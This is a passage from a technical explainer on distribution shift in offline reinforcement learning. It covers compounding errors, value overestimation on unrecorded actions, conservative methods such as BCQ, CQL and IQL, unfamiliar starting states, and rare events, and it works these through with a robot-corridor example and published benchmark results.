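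Over 24 steps, the error grew in 3 to 31 per cent of states, depending on the task and where the states came from. It shrank in at most 5.5 per cent, and the rest showed no clear trend. Over only eight steps, it grew in 40 to 85 per cent of states. Errors typically rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so a rate measured over a few steps would badly overstate the damage over a whole episode.

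Goyal then let the trained policy choose a new action at every step, giving it a chance to correct the error. States where the error clearly shrank were still rare, at between 3 and 88 per task. The policies often stopped an error from growing but seldom removed it. Goyal tested imitation policies with small errors, so these results don't show what happens after a hard push. Still, both runaway growth over a whole episode and active recovery seem unusual in tasks like these.

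### The time of the first unfamiliar step

Another way to bound the damage is to consider only when the policy first reaches an unknown state-action pair, without tracking how errors grow. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) do this in *MOReL*, a model-based method that divides all state-action pairs into known ones, where the learned simulator is guaranteed to be accurate, and unknown ones. They alter the simulator so that any unknown pair leads to a dead end called HALT, where every later step earns the worst possible reward.

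Let T be the first time that a policy, running in the real environment, takes an action that is unknown in its current state. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, for any policy, the altered simulator underestimates the real total reward by at most

(2R_max / (1 − γ)) · E[γ^T],

plus terms for errors in the simulator and in the estimated starting states. R_max is the largest possible reward per step, and E denotes the average over episodes. The first factor is the gap between the best and the worst total reward that any future could bring. The second discounts this gap according to how long the policy stays on known ground. In the other direction, the altered simulator can overestimate the real reward only by the error terms, so a policy that scores well in an accurate simulator of this kind will also do well in reality.

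With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the gap is 200 points. The expression is 181 if the first unknown step comes at time 10, 73 if it comes at time 100, 1.3 if it comes at time 500, and zero if the policy never takes an unknown step.

The bound on how much the learner loses contains the same expression, except that T is now the time when the *optimal* policy first takes an unknown step. As the dataset grows, the error terms shrink towards zero, but this term can remain. It measures missed opportunity more than danger. In the original level corridor, the best action at +30 was a hard left, which no record contained. The optimal policy takes an unknown step immediately there, so the bound allows the largest possible loss, but a cautious learner that steers gently loses only 3 points.

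Discounting also gives little weight to late disasters. At γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts for less than 1 per cent as much as the same crash at the start. That may be reasonable for a game score, but a collision late in a journey does as much harm as an early one.

### What time can undo and what it cannot

The bounds so far add up mistakes or lost reward, but whether a mistake is catastrophic depends on whether it can still be corrected afterwards. Foster and colleagues describe a standard measure of this, the recoverability parameter μ. It is the largest total reward, over all states and actions, that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

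Suppose the expert in the level corridor always steers gently back to the centre. Going straight at +20 loses 2 extra points, because the expert corrects the offset one step later. A hard right at +60 loses about 85 more points than a gentle left, because the robot hits the wall and the trip ends before any expert can correct it. When μ is small and each time step has its own rule, methods that let the learner practise and ask the expert for corrections can need far fewer demonstrations over long episodes. Foster and colleagues show that these methods have no general advantage over learning from recordings when one rule serves all steps, as in most practical work, even if μ is small.

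A small μ also offers little protection once an offline policy is deployed, because no expert takes over after a mistake. On the sloping floor, the driver's rule would bring the robot from 2.2 to 1.1 and then to 0.55, so the position is recoverable, but the learned policy drives the robot into the wall. The failure comes from the training, and a better policy could have prevented it.

That conclusion changes if the motor cannot steer harder than 1. Then the driver can do no better at 2.2 than the learned policy, and on a smooth floor the robot is certain to crash even though it hasn't touched anything yet. A crash can become unavoidable well before it happens, at a position that depends on the motor's strength as well as on the policy.

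Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the best possible policy could achieve from the unfamiliar state. Mao and colleagues estimated this for HalfCheetah, the running robot, by training a separate agent with unlimited trial and error until it stopped improving. Policies trained with two standard offline methods, CQL and TD3BC, tended to reach unfamiliar states from which even this agent's estimated total reward was extremely low. This suggests that the policies had reached bad positions and were not merely choosing poor actions in good ones. But the estimates may be unreliable in states that a well-trained agent rarely visits.

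No later action can correct a fall, a collision or a patient's death. In the sepsis example, by contrast, a clinician can often make up for too low a dose of fluids at the next decision. If errors are correctable and the policy drifts towards familiar states, the harm is roughly proportional to the number of steps it spends outside them. An irreversible failure can only be prevented beforehand, so a policy's skill at recovering from other errors does not help. Kumar and colleagues find that offline reinforcement learning can do better than imitation when there are few states in which it is critical to act exactly as the expert would. Unfamiliar states would also be less dangerous under this condition, since most wrong actions would be survivable.

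The reward may not reflect how serious a crash is. In the level corridor, a robot that gets stuck at +40 and drives straight ahead loses 4 points per step, or 200 over a full trip of 50 steps. A robot that hits the wall early loses little more than 100, so it ends with a higher total reward. Averaging also hides the severity of a crash. A policy that loses one point on every trip has the same mean loss as one that drives perfectly on 99 trips and loses 100 points in a crash on the hundredth.

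## How do the policy's own actions lead out of the data?

A policy can drive the robot out of its data by choosing one bad action that the driver never took in that state, even on a smooth floor, from a familiar starting point and with nobody nearby. Suppose the robot on the sloping floor is at offset 0.9, where the driver always steered −0.9. If the learned policy steers +0.9 instead, the next offset is 1.5 × 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.25. That is past the dividing line at 2, so if the policy then repeats its edge action, the robot hits the wall three steps later.

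The driver used +0.9 whenever the robot was at −0.9, so checking whether the command occurs somewhere in the data would not catch the mistake.

### How an action becomes overrated

As before, the robot loses 3 points per step for each unit of offset and 100 points for touching a wall. For simplicity, we leave later bumps out of the values. The driver halves the offset at every step, so a robot at 0.9 loses 2.7 + 1.35 + 0.675 + … = 5.4 points. From any recorded offset x, the driver's total reward is −6|x|.

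Every record has u = −x, because the driver never steers in any other way. The following estimate therefore fits all the records perfectly, whatever number we choose for c:

Q(x, u) = −6|x| + c(u + x).

In the records, u + x is zero, so the second term is zero and the data don't favour any value of c. At x = 0.9, the recorded action −0.9 gets the correct value of −5.4 for every c. The unrecorded action +0.9 gets −1.8 if c = 2 and −9 if c = −2. Its true value is about −124 if the policy repeats its edge action afterwards, because the robot crashes.

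If the estimate is −9, the policy doesn't select the action and the error does no harm. If it is −1.8, the policy chooses the action over the recorded one. High and low errors therefore don't cancel out, because the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. If ten unrecorded actions each independently have an even chance of being rated above the recorded one, the chance that at least one is rated above it is 99.9 per cent. Fujimoto and colleagues make the general point that extrapolation error need not be biased upwards, but maximisation turns it into persistent overestimation.

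The problem can occur without a neural network. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a table and a fixed dataset finds the optimal values for a different environment, in which every unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial table entry. If all entries start at zero, every unrecorded action in the corridor looks better than the recorded action at the same offset, because the real totals are negative everywhere except on the centre line.

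### How the error spreads

In Q-learning, the next action in the training target is always the one with the highest estimate, so the target becomes

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all next actions a′, recorded or not. Using one estimate to train another in this way is called bootstrapping.

Suppose a bump took the robot from 0.8 to 0.9 in one record, (0.8, −0.8, −2.4, 0.9). With γ = 1, the target is −2.4 − 5.4 = −7.8 if the next action is the driver's, but −2.4 − 1.8 = −4.2 if it is the overrated action. A policy that steers +0.9 next would actually get about −127. The estimate for a recorded action in a familiar state is now too high as well, and the next round of training spreads the error to states that led to 0.8.

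*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar et al., 2019) describes how errors in value estimates spread with a recursion. The total error of an estimate after one round is at most the new error from that round plus γ times the largest expected error at the next state. If the new error never exceeds δ, the total can build up to δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ at γ = 0.99. Training never directly reduces the error on unrecorded actions, so δ can be large.

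The growth may also continue without limit. The same network estimates the values of recorded and unrecorded actions, so raising one estimate tends to raise the other. Suppose all values are positive, the discount factor is 0.99, and the action the policy selects is always overestimated by 2 per cent. Each round then multiplies the estimates by about 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, and a thousand rounds multiply them by about 17,000. Goo and Niekum (2022), in *Know Your Boundaries*, call this a "vicious cycle", in which policy improvement selects the overestimated values and bootstrapping feeds them back into the estimates.

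Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimating the value of actions can be useful online, where it leads the learner to try actions it has little data on and correct its estimates. An offline learner first tries those actions in deployment, after training has ended, so it cannot correct them then.

### The collapse experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem with DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains a policy network alongside a Q-function. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and three datasets of about a million steps each. The first held all the experience of another DDPG agent trained with heavy random noise in its actions, which produced a wide variety of states and actions. The second came from a trained expert. The third grew while two agents learned from it at the same time, but only one of them acted in the simulator.

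In all three cases, the agent that could not act in the environment did significantly worse than the agent that collected the data. With the expert's data, it quickly learned to take actions the expert would not take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Its value estimates were highly unstable even with the varied dataset.

The side-by-side experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The passive agent still did worse in every trial, and its estimates diverged while the active agent's stayed stable. Only the active agent's mistakes showed up in the data, where training could correct them.

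Missing actions may not be the only cause of the trouble with the varied dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues list two other sources of error, either of which could have contributed. A finite sample gives inaccurate transition probabilities in a random environment, and training gives little weight to state-action pairs that are rare in the data.

Kumar and colleagues then ran SAC, another standard algorithm, on expert data from HalfCheetah, the running robot. The returns (total rewards) were negative, but the Q-values became so large that the plot needed a logarithmic scale. Levine and colleagues reproduce these curves and describe an "unlearning" effect, in which the return improves and then falls sharply as training continues.

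Larger datasets did not generally prevent this, although it looks like overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of a small dataset. More data of the same kind need not help. In the corridor, another 10,000 trips with the same driver would contain only steering of u = −x, so they would constrain c no more than the existing data does. Stopping training at the peak is also impractical, because finding the peak requires running the policy.

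Standard algorithms don't always fail, however. They can do very well on data with uniformly random actions. Levine and colleagues also cite QT-Opt, a 2018 Q-learning system that learned effective robotic grasping from about 500,000 attempts logged during earlier experiments, although further practice improved it considerably.

### Staying close to the behaviour policy

One family of methods limits how far the learned policy's actions may differ from the recorded ones. BCQ, the method of Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the data, adjusts the proposals slightly and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. They prove that, in a deterministic environment whose discrete states can be listed in a table, the underlying approach does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state.

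BEAR, from Kumar and colleagues, is designed to keep the learned policy to actions the behaviour policy might take, without requiring it to take them equally often. It compares actions sampled from the two policies.

TD3+BC, introduced in 2021, is simpler. It trains the policy to maximise

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action and λ sets how much the estimated value counts. This makes it easy to see what such a limit leaves behind. Suppose the false estimate with c = 2 persists, so that Q rises by 2 points for each unit of steering to the right. At 0.9, the best compromise is then u = −0.9 + λ. With λ = 0.1 the policy steers −0.8, which is close to the driver's action, but with λ = 1.8 it steers +0.9, as if there were no limit.

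Even the small lean can take the robot outside the data. At the edge of the data, x = 1, the policy with λ = 0.1 steers −0.9 instead of −1. An outward bump of 0.5 then puts the robot at 1.1, where the driver could never have been. The limit reduces the influence of a false estimate but does not correct it.

BCQ and BEAR also enforce their limits only approximately, because they rely on samples and learned models. Goo and Niekum observe that only experiments support BEAR's measure as a way to keep actions within the data, and only under certain conditions, such as using few samples.

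### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Another family leaves the policy free to choose but makes unseen actions look worse. The best-known example is CQL, or conservative Q-learning. Goo and Niekum write its penalty as

α[μ(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1],

where β is the behaviour policy, μ is a policy that favours actions with high estimates, and α sets the strength. If μ chooses an action every time and the driver chose it 1 time in 100, the penalty is 99α. If the driver never chose it, the penalty is infinite on paper. In practice, a network has to learn the penalised values from samples, so some overrated actions can survive.

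A strong penalty also discourages good actions that the data cover well. In the level corridor, the driver at +20 steered gently left half the time and went straight otherwise, and these actions are worth −3 and −5 respectively. If α = 5 and these values are held fixed, a policy that chooses gentle left 60 per cent of the time receives a 1-point penalty for that action and a 1-point bonus for going straight. Both actions then come to −4, so choosing gentle left more often brings no gain, even though the best policy would choose it every time. Goo and Niekum describe this as a general failure in which a heavily tuned CQL can do little more than mimic the dataset.

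They also prove that the first two families are closely related. In a common type of algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy, subtracting a penalty p from the values also limits the policy's actions, because it is equivalent to pulling the policy towards another one that chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(−p).

Goo and Niekum propose a better penalty, which is zero for every action that the behaviour policy takes with at least some threshold probability and infinite for the rest. This would let the policy always choose gentle left. But they must estimate the behaviour policy accurately enough to place each action on the correct side of the threshold, so they train a separate generative model. If that model wrongly gives +0.9 enough probability at offset 0.9, the penalty is zero and no longer protects against that action.

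### Learning only from recorded actions

A more radical option is never to evaluate unrecorded actions. IQL, or implicit Q-learning, replaces the maximum in the target with a learned value V(s′), which it estimates from recorded actions alone. It uses expectile regression, a kind of averaging that gives more weight to higher values. At +20 in the level corridor, the recorded actions have values of −3 and −5, and their ordinary average is −4. If the regression gives the higher value nine times the weight, the result is −3.2, which is close to the value of the best recorded action.

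This removes overrated unseen actions from the training targets, but IQL still trains its policy by imitating recorded actions, with more weight on those that seem better. Suppose a box stands in the middle of the corridor, and the driver passed it on the left as often as on the right. A policy that outputs a single steering command may learn the average of the two and drive straight into the box, which the driver never did. This can happen even if no action's value is overestimated.

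On the sloping floor, the driver took only one action at each offset, so IQL learns to copy the driver. The method is safe there only to the extent that the copy is accurate.

*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) describes a related group of one-step methods, which evaluate a policy once and improve it once. Errors cannot compound over repeated rounds because there are none. But a single improvement can still go wrong. The estimate with c = 2 fits the driver's data perfectly, and one unrestrained step towards higher values is enough to choose +0.9 at 0.9.

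### From a shift in actions to a shift in states

Limits on the policy's actions are meant to limit how far the states it visits can shift. The bound from Levine and colleagues, of order ε/(1 − γ)², measures the shifts in both actions and states by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

The bound guarantees little. Suppose γ = 0.99, which makes the multiplier 10,000, and the unstated constant is 1. By a standard inequality, the probability of being in any given set of states shifts by at most 10 percentage points if the divergence between the state distributions is at most 0.02. The bound guarantees this only if ε is at most 2 in a million. In the level corridor, where the driver chose gentle left half the time, the policy could then choose it at most about 50.1 per cent of the time.

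A policy that always chooses gentle left has an ε of about 0.69, so the bound allows a divergence of up to about 6,900, which rules out almost nothing. But this policy only visits states that the driver visited.

The bound is loose because it covers every possible environment, including those where each difference in actions drives the states further apart and nothing brings them back. In the corridor, steering towards the centre moves the states closer together. The square isn't always necessary either, because divergences add up to at most tε after t steps, and averaging over time with the usual discounted weights gives a bound of γε/(1 − γ), or 99ε at γ = 0.99.

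The bound gives no information in the sloping corridor. That driver always steers exactly −x, so the KL divergence is infinite for any other steering. At x = 0.9, it is infinite for both −0.8999 and +0.9, even though the difference between those two actions determines whether the robot crashes.

### Where restrained policies go in practice

Mao and colleagues examined the states that restrained policies visit. They trained policies with CQL, TD3+BC and their own method, SCAS, on the D4RL dataset halfcheetah-medium-expert, which mixes runs by a moderately skilled policy and an expert. They then ran the policies and collected 50,000 states from each, drew another 50,000 at random from the dataset, and plotted all 200,000 on one two-dimensional map using t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together.

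On this map, the unfamiliar, very low-value states described earlier, which CQL and TD3+BC reached, lie outside the region the dataset covers. The SCAS policy, which learns to steer back towards recorded states, stayed almost entirely inside it. The same kind of simulator produced the data and ran the test, and its physics are deterministic, so the policies' own actions most likely caused the departures. Small random differences in starting positions may also have contributed.

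The plots show that a policy can still reach states outside the data when its actions are limited, but they are a poor measure of how many. Distances on a t-SNE map can be misleading, and Mao and colleagues do not report what share of the states fell outside the data. Their sample also contains only one in forty of the full dataset's roughly two million records, so some states that look isolated on the map may have close neighbours among the records left out.

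The scores are also a reason not to read too much into the plots. On this dataset, TD3+BC scored 90.7, almost as high as SCAS at 91.7 and well above CQL at 75.6, despite visiting unfamiliar states. The comparison is rough, because Mao and colleagues plotted policies they had trained themselves but took the TD3+BC and CQL scores from earlier papers.

### What restraint costs

A tighter limit reduces the risk of overrated actions but may also exclude better ones. Kumar and colleagues express the trade in a bound on how far a learner falls short of the best possible policy:

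γ/(1 − γ)² · [C · δ + ((1 − γ)/γ) · α].

Here δ is the average size of the new errors on the data, C measures how far the allowed policies can stray from the data, and α measures how much is lost if the limit excludes the best policy (it isn't the α in CQL). Allowing more policies raises C and lowers α. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 9,900Cδ + 100α. If only the behaviour policy is allowed, C takes its minimum value of 1, but α can be large. If the allowed policies can reach states absent from the data, C can be infinite.

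One example is a small grid in which the goal is in the bottom-left corner but the recorded behaviour mostly leads to the bottom-right. With no limit on the actions considered, large errors in the value estimates spread from rarely visited parts of the grid into well-covered ones. Learning only the value of the recorded behaviour avoids most of that spread, but that behaviour mostly leads to the wrong corner. An intermediate limit, which allows every reasonably common action, contains the errors and still finds a good route.

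Early methods often gave up too much performance. Kumar and colleagues found that BCQ generally improved little on the behaviour policy. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that when one policy had collected all the data, the existing offline algorithms it tested did not outperform that policy.

The strength of the restraint still matters in newer methods. On halfcheetah-medium, where simple cloning scored 42.0, SCAS scored 46.6 with its standard restraint and 58.5 when Mao and colleagues reduced the restraint's weight tenfold. When they removed the restraint, value estimates diverged on the datasets they examined. The best weight lies in between and varies by dataset. Benchmark researchers can find it by running policies in a simulator, which isn't possible for someone with only hospital records.

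Wanjari subtracted a distance-based penalty from the rewards in IQL, aiming to restrain the policy more on actions that the data cover less well. On hopper-medium-replay, a dataset of mixed quality, the mean score over five runs rose from 80.1 to 98.9, and the standard deviation fell from 21.8 to 5.3. The penalty brought no gain on the corresponding HalfCheetah data (42.5 against 43.7). Because the original hopper scores varied so much between runs, the improvement in consistency is more convincing than the size of the average gain.

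On the sepsis records, IQL's policy chose treatments whose values under its own Q-function were slightly lower than those of the clinicians' choices, by 0.017 on average. With the penalty, the values of the policy's choices were 0.014 higher than the clinicians'. This is weak evidence of better treatment, because the same learned values were used to guide the policy and to evaluate it. Wanjari also calculates the penalty only for recorded state-action pairs, so the method makes thinly covered parts of the record less attractive but never directly evaluates an unseen action.

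Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Non-Expert Demonstrations* that limits should apply to the states a policy reaches rather than to its actions. Their method, ODAF, allows an unseen action if it leads to a familiar state. This could help a policy join good parts of different recorded episodes, even where no recorded action connects them.

On the sloping floor, limiting the policy's outcomes instead of strictly limiting its actions allows it to lose fewer points. When the robot is at 0.9, any steering between −1.85 and −0.85 keeps it within the driver's range, whatever the bump. The driver used only −0.9. On a smooth floor, −1.35 would put the robot on the centre line at once and lose 2.7 points instead of 5.4, but a strict limit on actions would rule it out.

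However, the learner has to know what the unseen action would do. ODAF assesses this using the uncertainty in an ensemble of Q-functions trained on the recorded data. The corridor records are not enough to determine the effect of steering, because u is always −x and they show only that offsets halve on average from one step to the next. This fits the true rule, x′ = 1.5x + u, but also x′ = 0.5x, under which the robot returns to the centre by itself and steering does nothing. Under that false rule, steering +0.9 at an offset of 0.9 leads safely to 0.45. If the driver had sometimes steered −0.7 or −1.1 at that offset, the records would have shown that steering matters, and the learner could have ruled out the false rule.

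## How do new starting points and chance lead out of the data?

A policy that never takes an unfamiliar action can still reach states outside its training data. A car may start a trip somewhere the recorded driver never did, or a chance event may move a robot to a position missing from the data.

### Why recorded starts cover so little

A dataset contains far fewer starts than steps. The 200 trips in the level corridor produced 10,000 records but only 200 starting positions. A benchmark dataset of a million steps, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, may contain as few as 1,000 starts.

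The starting states in a dataset tend to resemble each other, because people usually collect data in one place and with one routine. A laboratory returns its robot arm to the same pose before every attempt, and a hospital's records start with the patients it admits. Starting states in simulators can vary even less. Every episode of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, begins in the same upright pose, with random noise of at most 0.005 in each position and velocity.

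On the sloping floor, the driver started every trip between −1 and 1. Suppose the robot moves to a building with the same slope, where its charging dock stands at 2.5, only 5 cm from the wall. The policy that repeats its edge action steers −1, so the next offset is 1.5 × 2.5 − 1 = 2.75, which is past the wall at 2.67. In a wider corridor, the offset would keep growing, to 3.125 and then 3.69. The robot could have recovered from this start, since the driver's own rule would have taken it to 1.25.

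A limit on actions doesn't help here, because the data contains no action at 2.5 to compare with the policy's. BCQ's generative model would still generate actions there, but it would be extrapolating too.

In the worst case that Levine and colleagues describe, a policy errs at every step after leaving its data, so a trip that begins in an unrecorded state has mistakes at all H steps. If a share q of trips begin this way, unrecorded starts cause an average of qH mistakes per trip in the worst case. This number grows with H rather than H² because each trip has only one start.

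### Starting inside a hole in the data

Experimenters can create starting points that the data doesn't cover by deleting part of a dataset. Mao and colleagues did this with maze2d-open, a D4RL task in which a point robot moves around an open 3-by-5-unit rectangle towards a goal at (2, 3). They deleted every transition that touched the smaller rectangle between (0, 0) and (1.5, 2.5), a quarter of the floor, and started every test episode at a random position inside that smaller rectangle.

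The table gives averages over five training runs, with the spread between runs after the ± sign. MOPO is a model-based method that penalises uncertain predictions.

| Method | Steps to leave the hole | D4RL score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 84.7 ± 44.7 | 38.5 ± 25.4 |
| CQL | 63.8 ± 33.0 | 41.2 ± 42.0 |
| TD3+BC | 58.0 ± 35.7 | 63.9 ± 39.3 |
| MOPO | 50.6 ± 25.4 | 110.1 ± 78.8 |
| IQL | 37.7 ± 6.7 | 335.0 ± 114.9 |
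| SCAS | 22.8 ± 3.1 | 571.9 ± 2.7 |

Scores above 100 mean that a policy did better than D4RL's reference expert.

The large spreads fit the earlier point that training does not determine what a policy does outside its data. The five cloning runs used the same records and differed only in their random seeds, yet they took very different amounts of time to leave the data.

Time in the hole does not explain all of the differences in score. MOPO left about 13 steps later than IQL but scored only a third as much, so the two must also have behaved differently after leaving. Mao and colleagues give no scores for the same methods trained on the complete data, so it is hard to say how much the hole lowered each method's score. The task is also forgiving, because a point robot in an open room can't fall over and can only lose time.

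*RAD* (2025) describes a harder test in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. The experimenters deleted every recorded trajectory that entered the bottom-right region and then started the robot there. In a milder version, they kept 20 per cent of the region's data.

Their own method, DL-RAD, searches the successful recorded trajectories for states similar to the current one. It picks a promising state further along as a target and uses a diffusion model to plan a path to it. DiffuserLite is the planner it builds on, without the search. The scores are roughly the percentage of episodes that reach the goal:

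| Maze | Training data and starts | CQL | DiffuserLite | DL-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Full data, ordinary starts | 65.8 | 78.0 | 86.7 |
| Medium | 20% of region kept, starts inside it | 0 | 0 | 52.2 |
| Medium | None of region kept, starts inside it | 0 | 0 | 36.7 |
| Large | Full data, ordinary starts | 20.8 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| Large | 20% of region kept, starts inside it | 0 | 0 | 47.8 |
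| Large | None of region kept, starts inside it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The experimenters also tested MOPO and Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from the preceding part of an episode and a desired total reward. Both scored zero when started in the removed region, but they also scored zero from ordinary starts, so their scores can't be used to judge the effect of unfamiliar starts. The collapse of CQL and DiffuserLite is better evidence of that effect.

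Deleting whole trajectories also removes data from the rest of the maze, and the experiment doesn't control for this by deleting the same number of trajectories at random. CQL and DiffuserLite also scored zero even with a fifth of the region's data in place, so missing states may not be the only problem. A route from that corner may need more data than that.

Heading for a familiar state was not enough. A simpler variant of DL-RAD aimed for a recorded state near the robot without checking whether that state led to good results. When the dataset had no data from the region, this variant scored 13.3 in the medium maze and zero in the large one. DL-RAD also failed in the large maze, and *RAD* acknowledges that the method still depends on how much the dataset covers.

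In one test, without deleting any data, the experimenters took policies trained on one AntMaze dataset and started them in states from another. In the medium maze, this lowered DiffuserLite's score from 78.0 with ordinary starts to 6.7, and DL-RAD's from 86.7 to 43.3.

The results were less uniform for the simulated running, hopping and walking robots. The policies had trained on D4RL's medium-replay data, and the experimenters started them in states visited by a random policy. On the hopping robot, CQL scored 63.6 from these starts and 95.0 from ordinary ones, while DL-RAD scored 90.2 and 100.4. But on the walking robot, MOPO scored higher from the random-policy starts, at 78.6 against 39.0. Such a large improvement is hard to believe, and the two sets of scores may come from different set-ups. The starts may also have been less unfamiliar than intended, because medium-replay data include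 an agent's clumsy early attempts.

### When the whole environment is new

Some starting conditions, such as the layout of a video game level, last for the whole episode. Researchers call such a condition a *context* and treat it as part of the state. A policy that starts in a new level therefore can never reach a recorded state, because every state it visits includes the new layout. It can do well only if the network has learned something from the recorded levels that also applies to the new one.

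In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 games with program-generated levels. They trained an expert for each game with PPO, a standard online algorithm, and recorded a million transitions of its play on 200 levels. They then trained six offline methods on the recordings and tested them on 100 other levels. All the levels came from the same generator, so any test level could have been in the recordings but happened not to be.

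Behaviour cloning beat BCQ, CQL, IQL and two sequence models, including Decision Transformer, on both the old and the new levels. PPO, which had learned by playing, did better than all six.

Cloning usually suffers when the recorded play is poor, so Mediratta and colleagues also mixed the expert's data with play from a version half as good. Cloning still did best on new levels. When they trained on mixed data from a single level and tested on that same level, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning on most games, as earlier work had found.

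Cloning's advantage seems to come from learning the 200 recorded levels better, not from coping better with unfamiliar states. On the mixed data, performance fell by a similar amount from old levels to new ones for every method. Mediratta and colleagues note that researchers had developed the other methods on single environments.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for tasks with several agents. A form of offline reinforcement learning outperformed cloning on held-out tasks in all four environments. The paper suggests that its datasets contained a wider mix of good and bad play, which gives a learner that uses rewards more to learn from. This may be part of the explanation but probably isn't all of it, since cloning also won on Mediratta and colleagues' mixed data. However, their mixture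 came from only two versions of one player, and the two papers differ in their tasks and networks.

Mediratta and colleagues then varied the amount and the variety of data separately. Going from 1 million to 10 million transitions on the same 200 levels improved scores only slightly and hardly changed the gap between scores on training levels and new ones. Spreading 1 million transitions over more levels, up to 100,000, improved scores on new levels much more, even though 100,000 levels leaves an average of only ten transitions per level. This fits the distinction between steps and starts, because more steps on the same levels add no new contexts.

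The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the expert was also trained on the larger set of levels each time. An expert trained on 100,000 levels may play in a more general way than one trained on 200, so some of the improvement could come from copying a better expert.

A similar pattern appeared in WebShop, a simulated shopping website with more than a million products. An agent reads an instruction, such as a request for white Bluetooth speakers under $50, then searches, clicks and buys. The training data were 452 recorded human sessions, and the test used 500 new instructions. Cloning had the highest average score on both the training instructions and the new ones. BCQ bought exactly the right product slightly more often than cloning on the training instructions, but less often on the new ones. With longer training, all three methods tested did better on the training instructions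 and worse on the new ones.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the pattern of an offline method's pessimism about anything outside its data matters more in new contexts than the amount, although too much pessimism is one suspected cause of poor performance there. In their example, a two-jointed robot arm has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. In training, the arm's shoulder sits at one of four places on the circle, 90 degrees apart, and in the test it can be anywhere on the circle. The right joint movements are the same from every angle, so a network that learns this symmetry will succeed at new angles.

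Under certain conditions, a learner can provably underestimate values by any amount and still act optimally in the new contexts, as long as the underestimates are the same in all the symmetric training contexts. Much smaller underestimates can lead to failure if they break the symmetry.

Suppose the best action is worth 2 points more than the runner-up in each of two training contexts, and the network extrapolates this lead to a third. Lowering every value by 1,000 points leaves both leads at 2, so the policy still chooses the right action in the third context. But if slight pessimism cuts the second lead to 0.5, a straight line through 2 and 0.5 gives −1 in the third context, and the policy chooses the wrong action there despite being right in both training contexts.

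The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and a policy that already acts optimally in training. With ordinary networks on the robot arm, Weltevrede and colleagues found that symmetric pessimism did little harm above a certain level, even when it was ten times the largest possible return, but results worsened as uneven pessimism grew. Uneven pessimism arises easily in offline learning because people rarely record every angle equally often.

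### Missing a rare event, then meeting it

The robot starts only once per trip, but random events can move it at every step. Suppose loose floor tiles in the sloping corridor occasionally throw the robot 1.7 units (51 cm) to one side, with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps. The driver faced the same risk as the policy.

One recorded step passes without a jolt with probability 1 − p, so n recorded steps all do with probability (1 − p)^n. In m steps of deployment, the probability of at least one jolt is 1 − (1 − p)^m. The chance that the data contain no jolt and the deployed robot meets one is therefore

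(1 − p)^n · [1 − (1 − p)^m].

With p = 1/5,000, n = 1,000 and m = 10,000, this is about 0.82 × 0.86, or 0.71. These values of n and m correspond to only 20 recorded trips and 200 deployed ones.

Events of intermediate rarity are the most likely to cause this kind of surprise. Common events get into the data, and extremely rare ones probably won't happen in deployment either. For a dataset of 1,000 steps, the worst cases are:

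| Steps in deployment | Probability per step of the worst event | Chance of missing it, then meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,440 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 4,200 | 72% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 21,700 | 95% |

The chance in the last column depends almost entirely on how much longer the deployment is than the recording. A policy that runs for a hundred times as long as its dataset covers will probably meet something new, even if the environment hasn't changed. If the dataset is one month of recordings from one robot, a hundred robots running the policy will together reach that length in a month.

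Whether a jolt ends in a crash depends on where the robot is when it happens. If a jolt replaces the usual bump, the driver's rule takes the robot from x to 0.5x + 1.7. A robot jolted at the centre line lands at 1.7, and on a smooth floor the policy that repeats its edge action recovers from there. A robot jolted at 0.8 lands at 2.1, just beyond the dividing line at 2, and drifts through 2.15, 2.225, 2.34 and 2.51 into the wall.

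On a smooth floor, then, a jolt to the right causes a crash only if the robot is already beyond 0.6, where it spends about 3 per cent of its time. With the usual bumps there is no exact cutoff, and a robot that lands at 1.7 has about a 13 per cent chance of hitting the wall, while one that lands at 2.1 has about a 64 per cent chance. Averaged over the robot's usual positions, about one jolt in six ends in a crash. The chance that the 1,000 recorded steps contain no jolt and that a jolt causes a crash in the 10,000 deployed steps is about 24 per cent, much less than 71 per cent.

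A more skilled driver can leave a narrower record, which makes a policy copied from it more fragile. Suppose the driver had started within 0.5 of the centre and cancelled the slope completely, with u = −1.5x. Only the bumps would then move the robot off the line, so the data would contain no offset beyond 0.5 and no steering stronger than 0.75. A policy that copies this driver and repeats its edge action has its dividing line at 1.5. Every jolt lands the robot at 1.7, on the wrong side of that dividing line, and on a smooth floor it always crashes.

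### What an uneventful record can establish

If 1,000 steps contain no jolt, the probability p of a jolt at each step could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, because at that rate about 5 per cent of 1,000-step records would contain none. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper limit on an event's probability at about 3/n after n trials without the event. At that limit, the robot would experience an average of 30 jolts in its next 10,000 steps.

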